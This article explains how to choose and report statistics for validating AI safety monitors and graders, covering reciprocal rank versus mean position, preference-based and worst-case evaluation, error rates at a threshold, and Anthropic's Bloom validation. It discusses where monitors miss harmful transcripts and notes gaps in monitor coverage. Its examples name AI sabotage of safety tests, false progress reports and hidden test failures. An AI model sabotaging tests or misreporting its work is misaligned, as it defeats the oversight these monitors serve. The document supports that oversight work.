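| Transcripts read | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
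|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 10 | 19 | 27 | 28 | 30 | 33 | 37 | 42 | 48 | 55 |
| Proxy B | 9 | 17 | 24 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 49 | 52 | 54 | 55 |
| Proxy C | 8 | 17 | 27 | 34 | 40 | 45 | 49 | 52 | 54 | 55 |

A is ahead of both others at first but behind them from depth 4 to depth 9. B is ahead of C at depth 1 and behind it at depths 3 to 5. No pair is comparable, so the rules don't rank any of the three above another. The same holds for any harm scores that fall strictly from transcript 1 to transcript 10.

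A team that knows how many transcripts it will read can still choose among A, B and C. A is best for one or two transcripts, A and C tie at three, and C is best for four or five. B and C tie from six to nine.

B is never best on its own at any depth, but it can be best for a mixture of readers. If half of them read one transcript and half read six, the average harm found is 21.5 with A, 27 with B and 26.5 with C. Without facts about how people will read, someone has to make a value judgement about which readers matter most.

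Moffat and Mackenzie point out that graded labels also require choosing numerical values for verbal grades such as "somewhat" and "highly" before adding them up. Suppose one list has a highly harmful transcript followed by a harmless one, and another has two somewhat harmful transcripts. If "highly" is worth 1 and "somewhat" is worth 0.5, the first list is never behind. If "somewhat" is worth 0.75, the second list overtakes the first at depth 2, and the two are no longer comparable.

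### The dispute over averaging

Teams usually test a proxy on many searches and average the results, but Fuhr argued in 2017 that researchers should not average reciprocal ranks. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) developed this argument using measurement theory.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values has meaning, while on an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences also represent equal amounts. A comparison of averages should not depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two cities has the higher average temperature. But on an ordinal scale, squaring all the values is as valid as changing the units, and it can change which average is higher.

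Ferrante and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that also applies to two monitors. The first monitor's highest-ranked harmful transcript is at position 1 in one search and position 4 in the other, while the second monitor's is at position 2 in both.

| | First monitor | Second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Mean position | 2.5 | 2 |

The first monitor wins on mean reciprocal rank, but the second wins on mean position.

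Ferrante and colleagues require the possible values of an interval scale to be equally spaced. For a single query, precision and recall meet this requirement, but reciprocal rank doesn't. Rank-biased precision meets it only at p = 0.5. At that value, the first position has as much weight as all later positions together, so rank-biased precision fails Amigó's closeness threshold, and no value of p meets both requirements.

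They fix this by listing every possible score in order and replacing each score with its position in the list. On search data, this changed an average of 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly.

Sakai objected in 2020 that users might value the steps in reciprocal rank equally. In *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, Moffat made the same argument with an imaginary search company that finds users would pay 1 cent for results with a relevant document in first place, half a cent if it is in second, and a third of a cent if it is in third. The average payment in cents is then a valid average, and it equals mean reciprocal rank. Moffat also doubts that equal spacing improves reciprocal rank, because it would make a fall from position 99 to 100 as serious as a fall from first to second.

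In *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) replied that an interval scale has equal spacing by definition, and that a plausible reason for assigning numbers doesn't make them equally spaced. They agreed that the numbers should reflect something real, and said their remedy was not meant to make a metric's assumptions about users more defensible.

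Equal spacing seems too weak a test for choosing an agreement statistic. For a fixed number of items without ties, top-k overlap and Kendall's tau both have equally spaced values, because each step is one item for overlap and one pair for tau. But tau gives a misordered pair at the bottom of the ranking the same weight as one at the top. Supporters of top-weighted statistics reject that weighting, and equal spacing doesn't show that they are wrong.

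Moffat's requirement of an outside reason is more useful, and safety teams can often meet it. If every transcript takes about the same time to read, a case's position in the ranking measures how long reviewers take to reach it, and the second monitor in the example saves them time. To use mean reciprocal rank, a team would need a reason to think that finding a case second is worth half as much as finding it first.

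Averaging recall can also mislead, because recall depends on how many relevant items exist for each query. Ferrante and colleagues note that precision and recall always rank search systems in the same order on a single query if the systems return lists of equal length. When the scores were averaged over many queries in one collection, the Kendall's tau between the two rankings was only 0.86.

Averaging recall across behaviours can favour a monitor that catches fewer cases overall. Suppose a test contains two cases of sabotage and 20 of reward hacking. One monitor catches both sabotage cases and ten reward hacking cases, for an average recall of 75%. Another catches one sabotage case and 18 reward hacking cases, for an average of 70%, but it catches 19 cases in total while the first catches 12. The average is the right figure only if the two behaviours matter equally regardless of how common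 they are.

Ferrante and colleagues quote the search researcher Stephen Robertson, who suggests a practical check of whether the conclusion holds under different transformations of the scores. If the same monitor does best on both mean position and mean reciprocal rank, a team can choose it without resolving the dispute.

### Comparing two rankings without scoring either

Diaz and Ferraro (2022), in *Offline Retrieval Evaluation Without Evaluation Metrics*, avoid giving each ranking a score. They imagine users who want different numbers of relevant items and ask which ranking would satisfy each user sooner. For rankings X and Y with m relevant items, the preference for X is:

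preference = Σ p(i) × sign(yᵢ − xᵢ), with i running from 1 to m

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the positions of the i-th relevant item in each ranking, and p(i) is the share of users who want i items. The sign is 1 if X reaches the i-th item first, −1 if Y does, and 0 if they tie. The result runs from −1 to 1.

In an earlier example, one monitor ranked five sabotage transcripts 1st, 400th, 600th, 800th and 900th, and another ranked them 2nd to 6th. A user who wants only one case finds it sooner with the first monitor, but users who want two, three, four or five find them sooner with the second. If these five kinds of user are equally common, the preference for the second monitor is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, even though the first has the higher reciprocal rank.

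For graded labels, the method also varies the lowest grade that counts as relevant. With the ten transcripts, this gives 55 combinations of a harm cutoff and a number of transcripts wanted. If all combinations count equally, B and C each beat A by 21 to 3, and C beats B by 5 to 1, with ties in the rest. Rho and tau give the same order. If only the top three transcripts count, A ties with C and both beat B. The method doesn't need a score for each ranking, but someone still has to choose how much weight each combination gets.

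In tests on search and recommendation data, Diaz and Ferraro found that this method ranked systems much as average precision did (average Kendall's tau of 0.86) and less like reciprocal rank (0.45). It was also much better than the standard metrics at detecting differences between systems. It makes more use of scarce labels because it counts every relevant item equally, however far down the ranking the item is.

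One drawback is that the sign discards the size of each difference, so reaching the last case one position later counts as much as reaching it 5,000 positions later. Another is that pairwise preferences can form a cycle. For example, three monitors might place the same three harmful transcripts as follows.

| | First found | Second found | Third found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor X | 1 | 6 | 8 |
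| Monitor Y | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Monitor Z | 3 | 5 | 7 |

X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two to one. Diaz and Ferraro use a further procedure to combine preferences into an overall order, but no order can agree with all three results.

### The best-served and worst-served users

Diaz's later work considers users at the extremes instead of the average user. In *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation*, Diaz (2023) interprets reciprocal rank as the experience of the best-served user, who needs only one relevant item. Good systems often tie on this metric because any list with a relevant item in first place scores 1. Diaz breaks these ties by comparing the positions of the second relevant item, then the third, and so on. Two rankings remain tied only if all their relevant items are in the same positions.

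*Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra, 2023) compares rankings first by the position of the lowest-ranked relevant item, because its worst-served user needs every relevant item. That user could also be someone who needs only one relevant item, the one the system ranks last. In safety work, this might be an investigator looking for a kind of misbehaviour that the monitor handles especially badly.

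The two approaches can lead to different choices of monitor. In the sabotage example, the first monitor does better for the best-served user and the second does better for the worst-served user.

*Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) defends worst-case evaluation on ethical grounds, arguing that evaluating only by averages assumes utilitarian values. It recommends adding worst-case results to existing evaluations, especially for systems meant to serve the public good.

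A similar argument applies to a safety team for which one missed case could be a disaster. Diaz and colleagues report that their method remains fairly stable when labels are missing. But the worst case still depends on the harmful transcript that the monitor ranks lowest, and reviewers are least likely to find that transcript.

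## Which statistic fits which safety decision

A worst-case measure suits an investigator who must find every harmful transcript, but it is little use to an auditor who needs to find only one. Once a team states how it will use a proxy's scores, it can usually tell which errors are serious and pick a statistic that measures them. The table gives a recommendation for seven common decisions.

| Decision | Costly error | Main statistic | Report beside it | What both miss |
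|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one decisive item | Many checks before the first find | Checks until found, or reciprocal rank | Share of searches that fail within the budget | How many other harmful items exist |
| Send items to review under a fixed budget | A harmful item below the cutoff | Recall within the budget | Recall over a range of budgets | How severe the missed items are |
| Choose the best of several outputs | A worse output reaches the user | Recovery | Top-1 accuracy | Prompts for which every output is harmful |
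| Order models or methods | Two candidates in the wrong order | Kendall's tau, with an interval | The order of the leading candidates | Errors in the test scenarios themselves |
| Raise an alarm or pass a model | A miss or a false alarm, at different costs | Both error rates at the chosen threshold | Share of flags that are correct at the expected base rate | Changes in traffic or in the model |
| Compare two lists of causes with no agreed depth | Different leading causes | RBO at several values of p | Overlap at every depth | Whether either list is right |
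| Claim that nothing harmful was missed | An undiscovered harmful item | Upper limit on harm among unflagged items, from a random sample | The oracle's own miss rate | Harm that the oracle cannot recognise |

### Finding one item or filling a review budget

When each search stops at the first find, one very long search can dominate the average position but barely change mean reciprocal rank. If nine of ten searches succeed at the first item, mean reciprocal rank is 0.905 when the tenth takes 20 checks and 0.900 when it takes 2,000. The median number of checks shows the typical effort, and the share of searches that find nothing within the budget shows how often the proxy fails. Reciprocal rank is reasonable when people rarely look past the first few items.

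With a fixed review budget, the main figure is recall within that budget. A curve of recall over several budgets is also worth reporting because staffing changes, and if two proxies' curves cross, the better proxy depends on the budget. This happened between 200 and 400 reviews for the two monitors compared earlier. Where the budget is computing time and the team needs all of the top K items, the main figure is the cost of verified recall.

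### Choosing one of several outputs

When a team uses a safety measure to choose among outputs for the same prompt, the agreement statistic must compare only those outputs with one another and treat a tie as a failure to choose. Recovery and top-1 accuracy both do this if the team breaks ties at random.

Top-1 accuracy and recovery can differ widely. Landesberg gives an example with four answers of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A grader that always picks the second-best answer has a top-1 accuracy of 0 and a recovery of −27%, because 0.70 is below the average of 0.74. If the qualities were 0.90, 0.89, 0.30 and 0.20, the same grader's top-1 accuracy would still be 0, but its recovery would be 97%. Landesberg's minimum set for a deployment report adds the pooled and within-prompt correlations, which help explain a low recovery.

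If all four answers are harmful, a perfect grader picks the least harmful one and still has a recovery of 100%. A team that relies on selection for safety therefore also needs a minimum standard for the chosen answer, and it should validate that standard as a threshold.

### Ordering models or methods

Every position in a leaderboard matters, so a rank correlation over the full list fits. Kendall's tau is more practical than Spearman's rho because a team can convert it into a number of misordered pairs and list those pairs. The confidence interval should come from resampling the models as well as the test items. People mostly act on the leaders, so the team should also report which of the top few models the proxy and the oracle order differently.

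Even a perfect tau for the grader doesn't validate the rest of the test. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used SimpleAudit, a tool in which one model plays the user, a second model responds, and a grader rates the severity of any failure. Graders often disagreed about absolute scores, but they argue that much of this disagreement cancels when the same grader scores both models being compared. Changing the model that played the user, however, altered the comparison. When they applied the tool to a Norwegian public-sector choice between Borealis and Gemma 3, which model was safer depended on the category of scenario and the measure of risk.

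They also report the share of critical failures separately, because a high average can hide them. SimpleAudit rates each scenario from 0 (worst) to 4 and rescales the average to a scale from 0 to 100. A model with nine perfect results and one critical failure scores 90, while a model with ten mild failures, each rated 3, scores 75. The first model ranks higher even though it fails critically in a tenth of the scenarios.

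### Raising an alarm or passing a model

A decision that uses a threshold requires both the share of harmful items missed and the share of harmless items flagged at that threshold.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how tense and language affect models' safety, understates its grader's error rates by using the wrong denominators. The grader disagreed with human experts on 36 of 270 responses, missing 26 harmful ones and wrongly flagging 10 harmless ones. The paper divides both counts by all 270 responses, giving a false-negative rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%. Its precision of 94.4% implies that the grader correctly flagged about 169 responses, so about 195 were harmful and 75 harmless. The grader therefore missed 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 13% of the harmless ones. The paper's comment that the grader is "rarely too strict"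 does not hold for harmless responses.

A single agreement figure also doesn't show which way the errors go. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four graders with clinicians on 50 answers. GPT-5.5 passed 16 answers that the human reference failed, and failed only one that the reference passed. Its agreement was therefore 66%, and it made the tested models' pass rate 30 percentage points too high. If the 17 errors had split almost evenly, agreement would still have been 66%, but the pass rate would have been nearly right. The leniency was weaker when the most lenient clinician was the reference, so the direction of a grader's errors depends partly on who supplies the labels.

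*UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, found the same imbalance in three of its four graders. One of the three, Fanar, had twenty misses for every false alarm with one prompt, and about five when the prompt included examples. The fourth, ChatGPT, had more false alarms than misses.

One grader in that study also tended to refuse to judge the violations. How a team handles refusals can greatly change the measured recall. Suppose a grader refuses to judge 40 of 100 harmful transcripts and flags 54 of the other 60. Its recall is 90% if the team drops the refusals and 54% if the team counts them as misses.

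Thresholds don't carry over between graders either. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 language models rated the severity of failures in 2,904 coding sessions on a scale of 1 to 10. Some models were systematically harsher than others, so a team that replaces its monitor's model needs to set a new threshold.

Combining a monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate into one number hides the trade-off between them. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of good cases it passes, so a random monitor scores 0.25. A monitor with 87% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate scores 0.83, and so does one with 95% recall and a 13% false-alarm rate. In 10,000 sessions with 200 bad ones, the second monitor catches 16 more bad sessions and raises 784 more false alarms. The product is a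 fair summary for research on many tasks, but a team that staffs the reviews needs both rates.

### Comparing two lists of causes

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) fits cases where two attribution methods may return different documents and nobody knows how many of them an investigator will read. Computing it with p set to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.98 covers a wide range of reading depths.

For rank-biased precision, Moffat and colleagues repeat earlier advice to report the lower bound as the score, with the remaining uncertainty beside it. The same practice suits RBO when the lists are short. A plot of the overlap at every depth lets readers look up the depth they care about. If one method will supply candidates for the other, the plot should also show how many of each method's top items appear further down the other's list.

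Neither statistic shows that the shared documents caused the behaviour. To check that, someone has to retrain without them.

### Claiming that nothing harmful was missed

No agreement statistic supports this claim without a random sample of the unflagged items, and the 200 checks in the earlier example were far too few.

The team can work out the sample size from the claim it wants to make. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged sessions is harmful, it needs to check about 3,000 of them at random and find no harmful ones, by the rule of three. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the harmful sessions they read, rather than all of them, the number of checks rises to 3,000/0.8, or 3,750. The team can estimate the reviewers' recognition rate by mixing known harmful sessions into their queue, though these may be easier to recognise than the ones nobody has found.

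Sessions that the monitor never scored need their own sample, because recall on monitored traffic, however high, doesn't cover them. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that less than 0.1% of the traffic OpenAI meant to monitor was outside its monitor's coverage. At 0.1%, ten million sessions would include 10,000 unscored ones.

OpenAI says it evaluates its monitoring with methods that include tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. Recorded incidents and simulated attacks cover only cases that someone already noticed or thought of. Only an audit that includes unflagged traffic can estimate how much the monitor currently misses.

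### When a few items carry most of the harm

Ranks discard the size of differences in harm, and ordinary recall discards even the order. Where harm is very unequal, a team can weight recall by harm:

harm-weighted recall = harm of the items found / harm of all harmful items

Suppose reviewers can read 50 transcripts, and three in the whole collection are harmful.

| Harmful transcript | Harm | Position with monitor D | Position with monitor E |
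|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged safety test | 100 | 900 | 12 |
| False progress report | 5 | 8 | 300 |
| Hidden test failure | 5 | 20 | 450 |
| **Recall in 50 reviews** | | **67%** | **33%** |
| **Harm-weighted recall** | | **9%** | **91%** |

Monitor D finds twice as many harmful transcripts as Monitor E but only 10 of the 110 units of harm, so E scores higher when transcripts are weighted by harm. The weights have to be proportional to harm, and grades on a 1-to-10 scale usually aren't. If an expert had graded the sabotage 9 and the other two transcripts 5 each, using those grades as weights would have put D ahead again, by 53% to 47%. E scores higher only if the sabotage is worse than the other two transcripts combined. Reviewers may find it easier to judge whether that is true than to assign a number to each transcript.

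Harm-weighted recall is also much less certain than ordinary recall. In this example, almost the whole result depends on one transcript and one label. A team should also report how many items the monitor found at each severity level. Monitor E found the one severe item and neither of the two mild ones.

Gautam and colleagues chose their graders by severity level, which avoids harm weights. Their critical-miss rate is the share of cases rated critical or high by a reference grader, GPT-5, that the tested grader rates low or passes. It was 44% for the smallest grader, with 4 billion parameters, and near 10% for two larger ones. They argue that rank correlation is the wrong measure for this purpose, because a grader can rank models correctly while rating critical failures "low" or "pass". GPT-5 had a critical-miss rate of 4% against its own repeated ratings, so part of the 10% is probably noise.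 The reference is also a language model, and a severe failure that both graders underrate doesn't count as a miss.

### A reporting procedure

The following steps apply to any of the seven decisions.

1. **State the decision.** Say who will act on the scores, what they will do, and which error costs them more.
2. **Fix k, p or the threshold before seeing the results, along with the lowest acceptable value.** The minimum should come from the decision. Han and colleagues required a correlation of 0.80 because a published convention calls that "very strong", but the convention contains no information about how many harmful answers a grader with that correlation would pass.
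3. **Sample from the whole range of scores.** Weight each label by the number of items it represents. In the earlier example with two groups of transcripts, unweighted labels would put recall at 98% instead of 67%.
4. **State how ties and refusals count.** In the toolkit from Moffat and colleagues, RBO is the average over all ways of breaking the ties, while the other three measures divide the tied positions' weight equally among the tied items.
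5. **Report an interval and the oracle's agreement with itself.** Both should use the same kind of comparison as the main result.
6. **Repeat the comparison with one rival statistic, chosen in advance, and say whether the winner changes.** If it does, readers need to know which decision each statistic represents.

*Intent Laundering* (2026), a study of AI safety datasets, follows most of step 5 and shows why the last sentence of that step matters. On 100 randomly chosen responses, a grader agreed with the majority vote of three experts 90% of the time, with a 95% interval from 83% to 95%. Pairs of experts agreed with each other 82% of the time, and the paper concludes that the grader is reliable because its agreement rate is higher than theirs.

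A majority vote is less noisy than one expert, so it is easier to agree with. If each expert is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, two experts agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of responses, which matches the paper's figure. The majority of three is right 97% of the time, and a fourth, equally accurate expert would agree with it 88% of the time. By that standard, the grader is about as good as one more expert, which is still useful.

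### The procedure applied to Bloom's validation

Anthropic's validation of its Bloom graders is a good test of these recommendations because the company published both the validation and a benchmark that depends on it. Gupta and colleagues count a behaviour as present when it scores 7 or higher, so this is a threshold decision.

| Step | What Gupta and colleagues report | What a reader cannot conclude |
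|---|---|---|
| Decision and threshold | A threshold of 7, but Spearman's rho as the main validation figure | The miss rate and false-alarm rate at 7 |
| Sample | 40 transcripts from across the score range, covering 12 behaviours | Accuracy on any one behaviour |
| Ties | No stated rule | How much the tie rule affects the result |
| Uncertainty | Correlations of 0.86 and 0.75 for the top two graders, without intervals | How firmly Opus 4.1 leads |
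| Oracle's self-agreement | None | How high a correlation was possible |
| Rival statistic | Agreement in low, medium and high score groups for Opus 4.1 | Whether another grader makes fewer errors at 7 |

The score groups are the closest fit for the decision, but 40 transcripts is a small sample. If 13 of the 40 transcripts deserved a 7 or more and the grader caught all of them, the 95% interval for its recall would still extend down to 75%.

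Without the two error rates, nobody can convert the benchmark's figures into true frequencies. The relation is:

reported share = recall × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose two models show a behaviour in 2% and 8% of transcripts, and the grader has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. The grader would flag 6.7% and 11.8% of transcripts, so a fourfold difference would look less than twofold. The ranking would still be correct because the grader has the same error rates on both models. If its false-alarm rate were 11% on the first model's transcripts, it would flag 12.6% of them and the ranking would reverse.

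Gupta and colleagues also checked whether Bloom detects differences they had created on purpose. They instructed models to show ten unusual behaviours, such as flattery, and compared each with the same model without the instruction. Bloom separated the two for nine of the behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the uninstructed model promoted itself about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom detects large differences, but models near each other on a leaderboard may differ by much less.

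One experiment tested how much the ranking of four Claude models on self-preferential bias depends on Bloom's own settings. It used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement among the rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.63 across different conversation lengths, but only 0.38 across four levels of reasoning effort for the evaluating model. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of m rankings is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), so the rankings from different effort levels had an average pairwise correlation of just 0.17. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every setting, so it is much safer to conclude that it ranks first than to rely on the order of the other three.

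The validation also can't vouch for behaviours that it didn't include, and Bloom's users supply their own. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, from the British government body that tests AI models, states that researchers need to evaluate a grader "for the specific task at hand". The institute's researchers offer a way to do this during the main experiment. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, model each score as the result of several influences:

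φ = β₀ + grader effect + model effect + (grader × model) effect

Here φ is an underlying score, and estimated cutoffs divide it into grades from 1 to 10. The grader effect shows whether a grader is harsher than people overall, and the last term shows whether it favours a particular model. The method gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

Computing Krippendorff's alpha before and after removing each grader's average offset can separate constant offsets from random disagreement. In one demonstration, alpha between people and graders was below zero, meaning they agreed less than expected by chance. Alpha rose substantially after the researchers removed the offsets, so most of the disagreement came from some graders being harsher than others.

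Those results come from simulated data, as do the examples in the later version, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that the method can recover the kinds of bias the researchers built in, but they don't validate any real grader. For Bloom, the most useful term would be the grader-by-model effect, because Claude Opus 4.1 grades a benchmark that includes other Claude models. Estimating it would require human labels for every model in the benchmark, and 40 labels spread evenly over 16 models would give only two or three per model.
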